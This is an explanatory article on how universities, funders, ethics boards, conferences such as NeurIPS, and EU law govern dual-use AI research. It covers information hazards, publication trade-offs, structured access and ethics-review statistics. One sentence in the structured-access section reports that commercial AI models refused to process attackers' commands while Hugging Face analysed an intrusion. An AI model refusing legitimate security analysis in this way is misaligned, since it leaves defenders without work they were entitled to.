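# Academic governance of AI: how universities, peer review and publication norms affect AI risk

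## The institutions that can influence AI research, and when they act

Academic governance of AI is the influence that universities, research ethics boards, conferences and journals have over AI research. It is distinct from law, which states enforce, and from company policy, which binds a firm's own staff. Most of it consists of scientists deciding whether to fund, approve or publish other scientists' work. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, call this "governance from within" and see it as complementing regulation.

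Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, while researchers in most other sciences publish mainly in journals. The best-known machine learning conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Much of the evidence on academic governance of AI therefore comes from conferences.

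Much AI research is dual-use, meaning its results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a program that finds flaws in software can help engineers fix them and intruders exploit them. Published research reaches both groups, so publication norms matter. These norms are the shared expectations about what researchers publish, when, in how much detail and to whom.

A norm is a weak tool because someone who ignores it may lose standing among colleagues but suffer nothing else. A binding rule applies whether or not the researcher agrees to it, and breaking it carries a penalty. One example is a university's ban on staff starting studies on people without approval. A condition of acceptance applies only to people who want what the institution offers, so an author who dislikes one conference's conditions can submit elsewhere. The *Main Track Handbook* (NeurIPS, 2026) includes both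 conditions and norms. Its refusal to accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal is a condition. Its advice that authors put safeguards on models with a high risk of misuse, for example by making users agree to a code of conduct, is closer to a norm. The distinction is not fixed, though, because the organisers reserve the right to investigate breaches of their ethics code even after the conference and to revoke a paper's published status.

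### One project from idea to release

Suppose a doctoral student, her supervisor and a colleague at a company want to build a language model that writes persuasive messages tailored to each reader. They intend it for vaccination campaigns, but a fraudster could use it equally well. They plan to collect public forum posts, train the model on them, try the messages on a thousand volunteers, publish a paper and put the model online.

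Funders act first, because they can refuse a project before any work is done. The US National Science Foundation judges applications on two criteria, intellectual merit and "broader impacts". Prunkl and colleagues note that funders word such criteria mostly in terms of public benefit, which gives applicants little reason to mention possible harms. Asking about harm directly may not help much either. They cite an experiment by Owen and Goldberg in which applicants for British nanoscience grants had to list the environmental, health and social risks of their projects. Very few applicants addressed environmental effects, and none addressed future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and said in interviews that they had lacked guidance on how to do more. A funder's refusal also stops only the projects that need its money, so it doesn't stop research that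 a company pays for.

The next institution is the university's research ethics board, a committee that reviews research on people before it starts (in the United States, an institutional review board or IRB). The board can refuse the test on volunteers or require changes to it, and it acts early enough for a refusal to prevent the work. It considers harm to the participants, but what a stranger might later do with the finished model is generally outside its remit. If the team replaced the volunteers with another language model to score the messages, the board might have nothing to review.

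Collecting the posts and training the model may then take months, during which hardly anyone outside the team has an opportunity to object. The forum's owner may have terms of use, data protection law covers personal data, and whoever supplies the computing power could withdraw it, but none of these parties has the job of reviewing the project. NeurIPS expects authors who build a dataset from real people to ask for those people's consent or explain why they could not, but its reviewers read that explanation only after the dataset exists.

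Once the team has results, it posts a preprint, a paper made public before or without peer review. AI preprints usually go on the website arXiv. NeurIPS does not count a public preprint against a submission, and the organisers tell reviewers not to look for it.

The conference is where outside experts first examine the whole project. The team submits an anonymous paper of up to nine pages, with a checklist that includes research ethics and social impact. Three or more reviewers read the paper and score it, using a scale from 1 to 6 at NeurIPS. The *Evaluations & Datasets 2026 Reviewing Guidelines* from NeurIPS (2026) give a calendar that also applied to the main track. Reviewers had from 29 May to 25 June to write their reviews. Authors saw the reviews on 22 July and had five days to reply. They could answer criticism and report new results but could not submit a revised paper. The authors,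 the reviewers and the area chair, a researcher who oversees the review of a batch of papers, discussed the submission for a week. The reviewers and the area chair continued without the authors for another week.

The area chair then recommends acceptance or rejection, explains why, and discusses the decision with a senior area chair and the program chairs who run the conference. Reviewers' scores are advisory, and an area chair may overrule even a unanimous panel with a thorough enough justification. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) told area chairs that their judgement "largely determines our program". A reviewer who sees an ethical problem can also set an ethics flag, which brings in extra reviewers for that question. These reviewers can comment, but the power to reject the paper rests with the program chairs.

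Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, point out that researchers have usually chosen the problem, gathered the data, built the system and finished most of the experiments before a reviewer reads the paper. Prunkl and colleagues describe a 2015 case that shows how little reviewers can change by then. Researchers studying internet censorship had used the browsers of thousands of people, without their knowledge or consent, to test which websites were reachable. After a long debate, the program committee of SIGCOMM, a networking conference, published the paper with a statement at the top about the controversy. Rejecting the paper would have denied the researchers a publication, but it could not have undone the measurements.

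Reviewers can influence authors while the decision is open, since they can raise their scores in return for changes. Nishi and colleagues observe that this influence ends with a rejection, because the authors take the paper to another conference, where new reviewers may never raise the same concern.

The last step, releasing the code and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), is almost wholly the authors' decision. According to *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (Wernick and Meding, 2025), researchers usually upload code, models and data to public repositories such as GitHub or Hugging Face at about the time they publish the paper. Conferences encourage both caution and openness. NeurIPS wants safeguards on models that are open to misuse, but it also strongly encourages authors to supply code and data with accepted papers, and it counts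 weights among the things that let others reproduce a result. Once strangers have downloaded the weights, they can run and alter the model, even if the repository takes the page down or the conference revokes the paper.

### What a refusal can withhold

Machine-learning conferences can rarely keep a result from readers by rejecting a paper. Journals can do so in fields where readers wait for publication, at least until another journal accepts the paper, but machine-learning preprints are usually online before review begins, sometimes with the code. A preprint also secures much of the credit, because NeurIPS treats arXiv papers and published papers alike when reviewers judge what counts as earlier work. Rejected papers may even stay on the conference's own review website. ICLR releases all submissions and reviews after the decisions, and NeurIPS lets researchers make their rejected papers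 public.

The conference can withhold its endorsement, a place on the programme and a line on the authors' publication lists. These matter to a doctoral student looking for a job, so the threat of rejection may well change how she writes the paper and perhaps which project she picks next. It does much less to keep the present result from anyone who wants it. A journal can do more to limit access if it alone has the paper and the authors have not posted a preprint.

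### What European law leaves to academic institutions

The European Union's AI Act, the most prominent general law on AI, largely exempts research, including work that ethics boards and conferences do not cover. In the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models, including their output, that are specifically developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The amending regulation of July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but not these two.

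The legislators' reasons, given in Recital 25 of the Act's preamble (available in the AI Act Explorer), were that the Act should respect freedom of science and should not undermine research. They also wrote that research should in any event follow recognised ethical and professional standards. They named no body to check this, so in practice the task falls to the institutions the imagined team has just passed through.

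Whether the exemption covers releasing a model, the step where academic institutions are weakest, is open to dispute. Wernick and Meding argue that Article 2(6) covers putting a system into service for research and does not mention placing it on the market. Under the Act's definition, a system is available on the market once someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity, even if the recipient pays nothing. A free upload to a repository might therefore count, and a university group could take on a company's duties by publishing its model. Much depends on the word "commercial", since a group that gives its weights away can reply that its activity isn't commercial. The Act also has a separate exemption for free and open-source systems, with exceptions for high-risk and prohibited uses and for some systems that carry transparency duties. Most of the Act's obligations apply only to certain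 categories, chiefly high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The 2026 amendment delayed the main requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

The European Commission states that the AI Act does not cover research and prototyping before release, but this leaves open whether a release for research purposes is exempt. Interoperable Europe, a Commission portal, reports that researchers and others have asked for clearer guidance on using the research exemptions in practice. It is fairly clear that, before release, the Act adds little to what the university and the conference require unless the team tests its model in real-world conditions.

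### The 2018 proposal and three kinds of effect

The idea that peer reviewers should consider the social harms of computing research owes much to a 2018 proposal by a group led by Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University. *It's Time to Do Something*, the 2021 reissue (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues), criticized computer scientists for describing the benefits of their work but leaving out the harms, and compared them to doctors who describe a treatment without its side effects. It called on reviewers to require every paper and grant proposal to discuss its reasonably foreseeable negative impacts as well as the positive ones, and to support the discussion with references. Reviewers could start immediately, without waiting for conferences to change their rules.

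The group thought papers likely to do more harm than good should still be published, but that reviewers should be very critical of grant proposals for such work, since taxpayers need not fund research that hurts them. Researchers who kept choosing harmful projects would face pressure later, through hiring, tenure and promotion. Hecht told Quartz that having to present work "over and over again" with its negative impacts in plain view would affect people's decisions. Because preprints are not peer reviewed, the group also asked technology journalists to put the same questions to the researchers who post them.

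In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to include a statement on the broader impact of their work and asking reviewers to identify ethical problems. *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, the announcement of a NeurIPS workshop that year, records both praise for these changes and doubts about whether AI researchers have the expertise for the task. As of 2026, the separate statement is no longer compulsory, but authors fill in a checklist and may discuss negative impacts anywhere in the paper.

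Hecht and colleagues expected a chain of consequences. Authors would have to write about harm, writing about it would make them think, and they would then build different things. Each link can fail, so it helps to keep apart three effects that a measure might have:

- **What authors write.** The team adds a paragraph on fraud to its paper.
- **What authors do.** The team obtains consent from the forum's users, or drops the part of the model that profiles individual readers.
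- **What others can use.** A fraudster who looks for such a model finds none that he can download.

What a paper says about risk, what its researchers do, and how much harm follows can each change without the others. Researchers can write a paragraph on fraud in an afternoon and may leave the project unchanged. Hecht and colleagues expected some authors to paste in stock statements and considered even those better than silence. Such statements do improve the paper, but they reveal little about the research. A team can also keep its weights private without mentioning risk in the paper. Even abandoning the project won't hinder a fraudster if another laboratory has released something similar.

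The conferences' own statistics are hard to interpret for this reason. Suppose the number of papers with an ethics flag fell by half in a year. Authors might have taken up safer projects, or learned which phrases alarm reviewers. Reviewers might have grown tired of flagging, or the organisers might have changed the form. Risky papers might also have gone to another conference, or straight to arXiv. Any of these could explain the fall, and the fall would not measure what a fraudster can download. A count of ethics reviews can also miss some of the clearest violations, because NeurIPS tells reviewers who see one to alert the area chair instead of asking for an ethics review.

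A rise in flagged submissions is just as hard to interpret. Nishi and colleagues counted 107 at ICLR in 2022 and 1,100 in 2026, but the conference itself also grew rapidly in those years. Finding out how authors respond to flags requires comparing the methods in successive versions of the same project. Even that comparison misses authors who gave up a project because of a flag, since they leave no second version.

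## Theory: when publishing research helps attackers more than defenders

Restrictions on publication rest on the idea that some true findings do harm once they spread. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without details, as when knowing that a fission bomb is possible helps someone who sets out to build one. An attention hazard can come from information that is already public, because an adversary has many ways to do harm and benefits when someone points out the best ones.

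The persuasive language model from the previous section could pose all of these. Its weights would be a data hazard, the finding that tailored messages work would be an idea hazard, and a newspaper story about its value to fraudsters would be an attention hazard. Bostrom notes that secrecy is also risky, because an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the secret is worth having.

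### The factors that decide the balance

Bostrom listed harms without comparing them with benefits. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) made part of that comparison for AI research by asking whether publishing a result would increase or reduce its misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote during the argument over OpenAI's delayed release of its text generator GPT-2, when researchers were borrowing arguments from computer security. People who find a software flaw usually warn the maker before telling the public, and Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this custom suited AI.

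How much harm publication adds depends on whether attackers would have discovered the knowledge themselves or learned it from one another anyway, and on whether they can use it. To use it, they have to notice the research and understand it, and they may need money, equipment or skills that the paper doesn't supply. Defensive research can also help attackers, since the design of a detector shows them what to evade.

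Defenders benefit from published research only if it tells them something new, someone then works on a solution, an effective solution exists, and that solution can spread easily. Warnings are more useful for systems with many hidden weaknesses than for technologies with one obvious misuse, which defenders already know about. A solution spreads easily when the owner of a website can repair it for every visitor at once, but not when a million owners of door locks each have to act separately.

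Software flaws do well on most of these counts because engineers can often write a patch within weeks, and many programs install it automatically. Locks do badly because they are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up the master-key system. Some knowledge, such as the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge, offers defenders almost nothing, since it doesn't help them build better shelters.

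Shevlane and Dafoe argued that much AI misuse is hard to fix because it exploits social habits. In 2019, for example, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and engineers cannot patch that habit. Automatic detection is of limited help, because attackers can train their systems against the detector. The developers of Grover, a fake news generator, found that articles which got past their detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless they retrained it on many of them. A detector for faked voices might also have to monitor ordinary calls, and it would sometimes flag innocent ones.

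Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They argued from analogies and a handful of examples, and did not measure harm. They also considered only security, leaving out other benefits of open science such as economic growth and faster discovery. A negative result in their framework is therefore a reason for caution, but it does not settle whether to publish.

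### Attackers in the "Goldilocks zone"

Publication makes the most difference to attackers who are skilled enough to apply a result but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

Different parts of a publication help different attackers. A strong scientific insight matters most to capable groups that had almost reached it. Code matters more to weaker groups, since a capable one could rebuild it from the paper. Weights matter most to people who cannot afford to train the model. A university worried about small-time fraudsters should therefore scrutinize the weights most closely, while one worried about a foreign intelligence service may have more reason to worry about the paper.

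The number and skill of likely attackers also matter. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) reasoned in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that scientists can share an easily discovered hazard widely if the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, because such attackers probably know about it already. If they are numerous and unskilled, publishing even an easily discovered hazard is risky, because many of them would never have found it themselves.

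### A worked example

A rough calculation shows how the factors combine. All the numbers in it are invented.

Added harm = attackers × chance they lacked the knowledge × chance they can use it × harm each

Prevented harm = existing harm × chance of a fix × share of systems fixed

"Existing harm" is the harm that attackers who already have the knowledge would cause if nobody published it. "Chance of a fix" includes only fixes that defenders would not have found without the publication.

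| | Software flaw | Text generator |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance they lacked the knowledge | 40% | 40% |
| Chance they can use it | 50% | 50% |
| Harm each | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Added harm | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Existing harm | $5.0 million | $5.0 million |
| Chance of a fix | 95% | 60% |
| Share of systems fixed | 80% | 10% |
| Prevented harm | $3.8 million | $0.3 million |
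| Net effect of publishing | $1.8 million less harm | $1.7 million more harm |

The attackers are identical in the two columns, so the difference comes entirely from the defenders. For the flaw, the fix is a patch. For the text generator, it might be a detector, which every email provider and social network would have to install. If the detector became as dependable as the patch, with a 95% chance of working, but still reached only 10% of systems, it would prevent $475,000 of harm, far less than the harm publication adds. If it kept its 60% chance of working but reached 80% of systems, it would prevent $2.4 million, more than publication adds. With these numbers, spreading the fix more widely reverses the result, while making it more dependable does not.

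The formula slightly overstates the harm from publishing because it ignores that a fix would also stop some of the new attackers. With that effect included, total harm falls from $5 million to about $1.7 million for the flaw and rises to about $6.6 million for the generator, so neither conclusion changes.

Averaging across different kinds of attacker is a more serious problem, so an estimate has to treat each group separately. Suppose half the attackers are amateurs who lack the knowledge and couldn't use it, and the other half are experts who could use it but already have it. Publication empowers none of them, but multiplying the share who lack the knowledge (50%) by the share who could use it (50%) suggests that it empowers a quarter.

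### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying another group would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this consideration because they want researchers to choose the policy they would like the whole field to follow. If ten groups each publish because they expect the others to, their predictions come true only because every group reasoned the same way.

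This reply works well for a conference, which sets rules for thousands of authors at once. It is weaker for a single team whose rivals have made clear that they will publish, because that team's silence causes little delay, whatever norm it would like the field to adopt. The exclusion also covers only publication by other researchers, so the chance that an attacker will make the discovery independently still counts.

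### The unilateralist's curse

Teams that want to avoid harm can still publish too much if each decides alone, because one publication is enough to make a result public. Suppose that 20 teams hold the same harmful result and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all 20 judge correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 64%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their model, each of N agents estimates the value of an action, and each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If p is the chance that one agent mistakes a harmful action for a good one, the chance that at least one agent acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The group can err even if no agent is selfish or biased towards optimism, because a single agent's overestimate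 can be enough for the action to be taken. If the action's true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, a group of four agents has about a 50% chance of making this mistake.

Academic publishing has this structure, since authors can resubmit a rejected paper elsewhere and need only one conference to accept it. Suppose the 20 teams are instead 20 conferences, each with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the harmful paper. If one conference never made this mistake, the chance that the paper appeared somewhere would fall only from 64% to 62%. If all 20 halved their error rates, it would fall to about 40%. A rule shared among conferences can therefore achieve much more than a strict rule at one of them, although neither stops authors from posting a preprint.

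Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity," under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They can share their evidence before deciding or, if they cannot communicate, each can demand a larger expected benefit before acting. They can also accept a group decision even if they disagree with it. In the model, if 20 teams vote and each has an independent 5% chance of making the same mistake, the chance that 11 or more make it is less than one in a billion. But real teams read the same papers and share the same assumptions, so their mistakes may not be independent. If all 20 always erred together, the chance of a mistake would be 5% with or without a vote.

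Scientists have made such collective decisions before. American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming it. In the early 2000s a group of journals agreed to screen papers for material prone to misuse and to seek outside advice on them. For AI, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) suggested expert panels to help set an acceptable level of risk, and a record of papers refused because of their dangers. A conference could use such a record to check whether another had already refused a paper, but if the record were public, attackers could also use it to find dangerous research.

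The same arithmetic is also a reason not to give many people a veto. If a beneficial paper needed the consent of 20 committees, each with a 5% chance of wrongly refusing it, the chance that at least one would refuse would again be 64%. Requiring unanimous approval to curb excessive publication would therefore result in too little.

Bostrom and colleagues raise another objection themselves, this one from history. Much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and the principle seems to imply that Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. They answer that successful defiance may be more memorable than failed defiance, and that a vote including outsiders might have supported Ellsberg. They also think that older societies may have been too deferential for other reasons, so the curse happened to push them in a useful direction. A forum post,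 *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, replies that these other pressures persist. Dissenters still lose funding and promotion, so a general rule of conformity would slow progress further, and people already understand the dangers of sharing weapons technology without such a rule. One commenter added that the model assumes people share an idea of the common good, which Galileo and the Catholic Church did not.

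Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks existing institutions often deal with the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug can pass it on despite doubts about side effects, because later trials are meant to catch them. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and in 2016 he placed future AI in all three categories. His drug example suggests a distinction within AI research between early theoretical insights, which may need years of further work during which others can object, and model weights, which go straight to users with no later trial.

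### Whom withholding delays

Withholding buys time only if the people it is meant to stop have no other source. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, first posted in July 2026, built a mathematical model of this problem. A laboratory already has a dual-use AI model and can choose one of these policies:

- keep it on the laboratory's own servers and control access
- give it to selected defenders first and release it publicly later
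- release the weights at once with built-in safeguards
- release the weights at once with few restrictions

When a developer hosts a model without releasing its weights, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can look for a substitute by stealing the weights, training a copy on the model's answers or using a rival's release. Defenders spread across many organisations can look for substitutes too. Opportunists misuse a model only if it is easy to get.

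Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance per unit of time of finding a substitute for the laboratory's model. At a rate of λ per year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of still having no substitute after t years is e^(−λt). In the illustrative baseline, the rate is 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so their average waits are 1.05 and 1.43 years. If the laboratory withholds its model for a year, there is a 39% chance that adversaries still lack a substitute and a 50% chance that defenders do. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it helps defenders more because they are more likely to lack a substitute.

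The main result generalises this. Withholding a capability gives adversaries more time with it than defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster. If defenders find them faster, withholding gives defenders more time. For example, if adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, release increases adversaries' chance of having the capability after a year by about 3.7 times as much as it increases defenders'. Withholding delays opportunists most because they have hardly any other source. They are close to the "Goldilocks zone", since they can use a finished model but could not have built one.

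None of this shows that the laboratory should release the weights. Commey ranks the policies by total welfare, which is benefits minus continuing harm and a one-time loss, included because nobody can recall released weights. Higher scores are better. At the baseline, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores −1.067, immediate release with safeguards −1.112, controlled access −1.459, and release with few restrictions −1.955.

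The ranking depends heavily on the inputs, which Commey chose for illustration. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, release with safeguards came first in 43.6%, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and release with few restrictions in 6.8%. Controlled access came first in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest. Overall, it came first in 7.7% of cases when Commey narrowed the input ranges and 32.3% when he widened them. Because the percentages depend on the chosen ranges, they are not probabilities that a policy is right. The point about relative speed is more useful, because reviewers can use it to decide what to find out.

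In the model, a head start helps defenders only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months, a one-year head start succeeds about 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would do barely better. Commey adds that producing candidate attacks on software often costs less than checking every patch, so the worked example of a software flaw may be too favourable to publication.

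Nobody has measured the speeds that Commey's model requires. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months in tests during 2025. But Commey points out that a gap between release dates doesn't measure how long an adversary needs to acquire and use a substitute. He also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, although a rival's public release would reach both on the same day.

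Commey counts releases by rivals, while Shevlane and Dafoe exclude other researchers' publications. Commey's approach suits a laboratory that cannot influence its rivals and has to take their releases as given. Shevlane and Dafoe's approach suits conferences agreeing on a common rule, because they are trying to change what the rivals do.

### Structured access

Structured access is a middle option between secrecy and full publication, in which people can use a model under certain conditions but don't receive a copy. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) separates controls on use, which govern who may use the model and for what purpose, from controls on modification, which stop users from removing those limits or building a version without them. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example, since approved users reached it through a website or a programming interface while the weights stayed on the company's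 servers.

Shevlane doubts that researchers can make a dual-use tool safe by publishing only part of it, because people either know too little to use the tool or know enough to use it for anything. Microsoft researchers once released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could do nothing with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the whole system. A provider that hosts a model can instead require users to log in, watch for abuse and withdraw a capability that proves harmful. The imagined team could offer its model to health agencies in this way, though it would have to pay for and supervise the service for as long as it ran.

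The need to replicate results is a strong argument for more openness. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence for safety. Lewis and colleagues observe that this severely limited how many groups could work on a countermeasure. When other laboratories received the bacteria, their tests contradicted the earlier findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins. Researchers can do some checking on a hosted AI model, and Shevlane suggests letting academics test its internal workings remotely. But if the provider changes or withdraws the model, earlier experiments can become impossible to repeat.

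Outside scrutiny raises a similar difficulty. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends structured access so that academics, including social scientists and ethicists, can study industry's models independently. It also warns that unequal access could entrench inequalities between institutions, and calls for standard procedures. Users with access still depend on the provider's rules. Commey describes how Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, tried to analyse an intrusion into its systems in July 2026. Commercial models refused to process the attackers' commands, so the company finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside providers.

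Critics also object that structured access concentrates power in whoever grants it. Shevlane replies that developers could hand decisions about access to another body, or that governments could regulate them. Either would limit the developer's discretion, but someone would still decide who may use the model. Commey notes that a company earning money from controlled access may restrict more than is good for society. A company can also release too much, for instance to undercut a competitor, if the harm from misuse falls on other people. A developer's preference for restricting or releasing a model is therefore poor evidence that society would benefit.

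### The disclosure ladder

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, published a more detailed scheme in July 2026. It applies to research on preventing harm from AI, including alignment, the work of keeping a system's behaviour acceptable to people. Navaie wants researchers to release the evidence for a safety claim even when they withhold material that would help someone misuse a system. Drug companies do something similar when they publish trial results without explaining how to make the drug. The ladder has four levels:

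- L0: the code, evaluation methods and overall results are public, along with the data where the law allows.
- L1: the material is public except for dangerous details, such as certain prompts or weights, and the researchers record why they removed them.
- L2: vetted outsiders receive the sensitive material under agreed terms so that they can repeat or attack the work.
- L3: the researchers announce now that they are withholding something and why, and release it once the risk has fallen or protections exist.

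A committee including the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert would approve each restriction. Its members would write down who could misuse the material, how likely and how serious the harm would be, and whether a milder restriction would be enough. They would also set a date or condition for reconsidering the restriction. A public log would list the members' names and the type of material withheld. Anyone could appeal to a new committee, at least half of whose members had no part in the original decision.

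The ladder addresses part of the case for openness, since critics would know that a restriction exists and whom to challenge. Replication would depend on L2 working in practice, and there is little sign that independent checks are already common. In Navaie's pilot review of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attack test of its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%.

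The scheme has some of the problems described above. Vetted outsiders who receive weights under L2 can pass them on, which Shevlane gives as a reason to prefer hosted access. The notice required under L3 could create an attention hazard, because attackers could learn from it that something valuable exists. Vaguer wording would reduce that danger but give critics less to contest. The committee would also have to act before the authors post a preprint, which usually rules out leaving the decision to a conference.

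## Conference records: how ethics review works and what it decides

Conferences usually act too late to restrict a result, but they can still change the paper. Several have run ethics reviews since 2020, and their organisers have published figures on which papers reviewers flagged and what happened to those papers.

### The NeurIPS procedure in 2026

Authors first complete the checklist, which every submission must include. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" answer is typically not a reason to reject a paper and that they should reward authors for being open about limitations and possible harms. However, discussing harms in the main text leaves less room for other material, because it counts towards the nine-page limit.

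The technical reviewers then judge the paper partly by the NeurIPS Code of Ethics. The Code covers harm done during the research (underpaid workers, data taken without consent), harm that the results might do later, and steps that authors can take against both. On the review form, reviewers can report no concern or a very minor one, or flag one or more of eight kinds of major concern:

- improper research on human subjects
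- data privacy, copyright and consent
- data quality and representativeness
- safety and security
- discrimination, bias and unfairness
- deception and harassment
- environmental impact
- human rights, including surveillance

Someone reviewing the imagined team's persuasive language model might flag deception, and also consent if the team had not asked the forum's users.

NeurIPS reviewers should use these flags only when they are unsure about a concern that would be a reason to reject the paper if confirmed, and they should not also lower their score for it in the meantime. If they are sure there is a problem, they go straight to the area chair. NeurIPS gives two examples of clear problems: a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, and a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method. The second can lead to a request for revision or to rejection, so a paper could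 be rejected for not discussing misuse without any ethics reviewer reading it. Ethics also affects the ordinary score, because the two highest grades are for papers with no unaddressed ethical considerations.

Flagged papers go to ethics reviewers, whom the conference recruits separately. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each reviewer to take up to five papers and review them between 6 and 20 July, or during an emergency period that ran until 13 August. Ethics reviewers assess the risks in light of the Code and recommend changes. Authors see the comments without the reviewers' names and can reply, and the technical reviewers and area chair consider the comments when they discuss the paper. The main ethics review period ended two days before authors received their reviews, so most authors could presumably answer the ethical and technical criticism together.

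The 2026 call and NeurIPS (2024) both describe the main reviews as the only process for accepting or rejecting papers. But both also say that the program committee may, in rare situations, reject a paper that grossly violates the Code, taking the ethics reviewers' recommendations into account. The 2026 handbook allows this regardless of the paper's scientific quality. When the conference rejected papers this way in the past, it invited the authors to revise and resubmit them.

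### From impact statement to code of ethics

When NeurIPS introduced its impact statement in 2020, it published few criteria. Researchers submitting very theoretical papers could write that a discussion of impact did not apply. According to Prunkl and colleagues, reviewers could flag a paper for ethical concerns, and the organisers passed it to a pool of ethics advisers if its technical reviews were strong. *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) acknowledged that in 2020 there were no public guidelines on which practices or outcomes raised ethical issues in a submission.

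A committee of AI ethicists, legal scholars and machine learning researchers filled that gap with guidelines in two parts, one on the social impact of results and one on research practice, such as how authors obtained personal data. In the same year, the program chairs made the impact statement part of the longer checklist. The conference also began sending every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, even those unlikely to be accepted. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) argued in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that the extra work was justified because all authors could learn from the comments.

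A provisional code of ethics followed in 2022, along with a list of datasets that researchers should no longer use, as Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) describe in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*. The final Code came in 2023, when NeurIPS (2023) also began requiring main-track reviewers to name the area of ethics involved when they flagged a paper. By 2026 the review form had a separate category for safety and security, whereas earlier forms had combined security with privacy.

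### Flags and decisions from 2020 to 2023

The following counts come from the chairs' reports and Prunkl and colleagues' account. The datasets track is a separate part of the conference for papers that present new data or tests. The reports' figures for 2022 differ, so both sets are included. The earlier report has no submission totals, so the rows with its counts use the later report's totals.

| Year and track | Submissions | Flagged | Reported outcome | Source |
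|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | not given | 13 referred to advisers | 4 rejected, 7 conditionally accepted | Prunkl and colleagues |
| 2021, main | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 1 rejected on ethical grounds, 8 conditionally accepted | Bengio and colleagues |
| 2021, datasets | not given | 10 | 1 rejected partly on ethical grounds | Bengio and colleagues |
| 2022, main | 10,411 | 419 (4.0%) | at least 103 with no apparent issue | Luccioni and colleagues |
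| 2022, datasets | 447 | 81 (18.1%) | 31 with confirmed issues, 4 of them severe | Luccioni and colleagues |
| 2022, main, later figure | 10,411 | 362 (3.5%) | not given | NeurIPS |
| 2022, datasets, later figure | 447 | 112 (25.1%) | not given | NeurIPS |
| 2023, main | 12,345 | 395 (3.2%) | not given | NeurIPS |
| 2023, datasets | 976 | 107 (11.0%) | not given | NeurIPS |

The fall from four ethics rejections in 2020 to one in 2021 is weaker evidence of leniency than it looks. The 13 papers reviewed in 2020 had already done well with the technical reviewers, while the 265 in 2021 included many that would have failed technical review anyway. Only 16% of the 265, about 42 papers, were accepted. Even measured against 42 papers, one rejection is a much lower rate than four out of 13.

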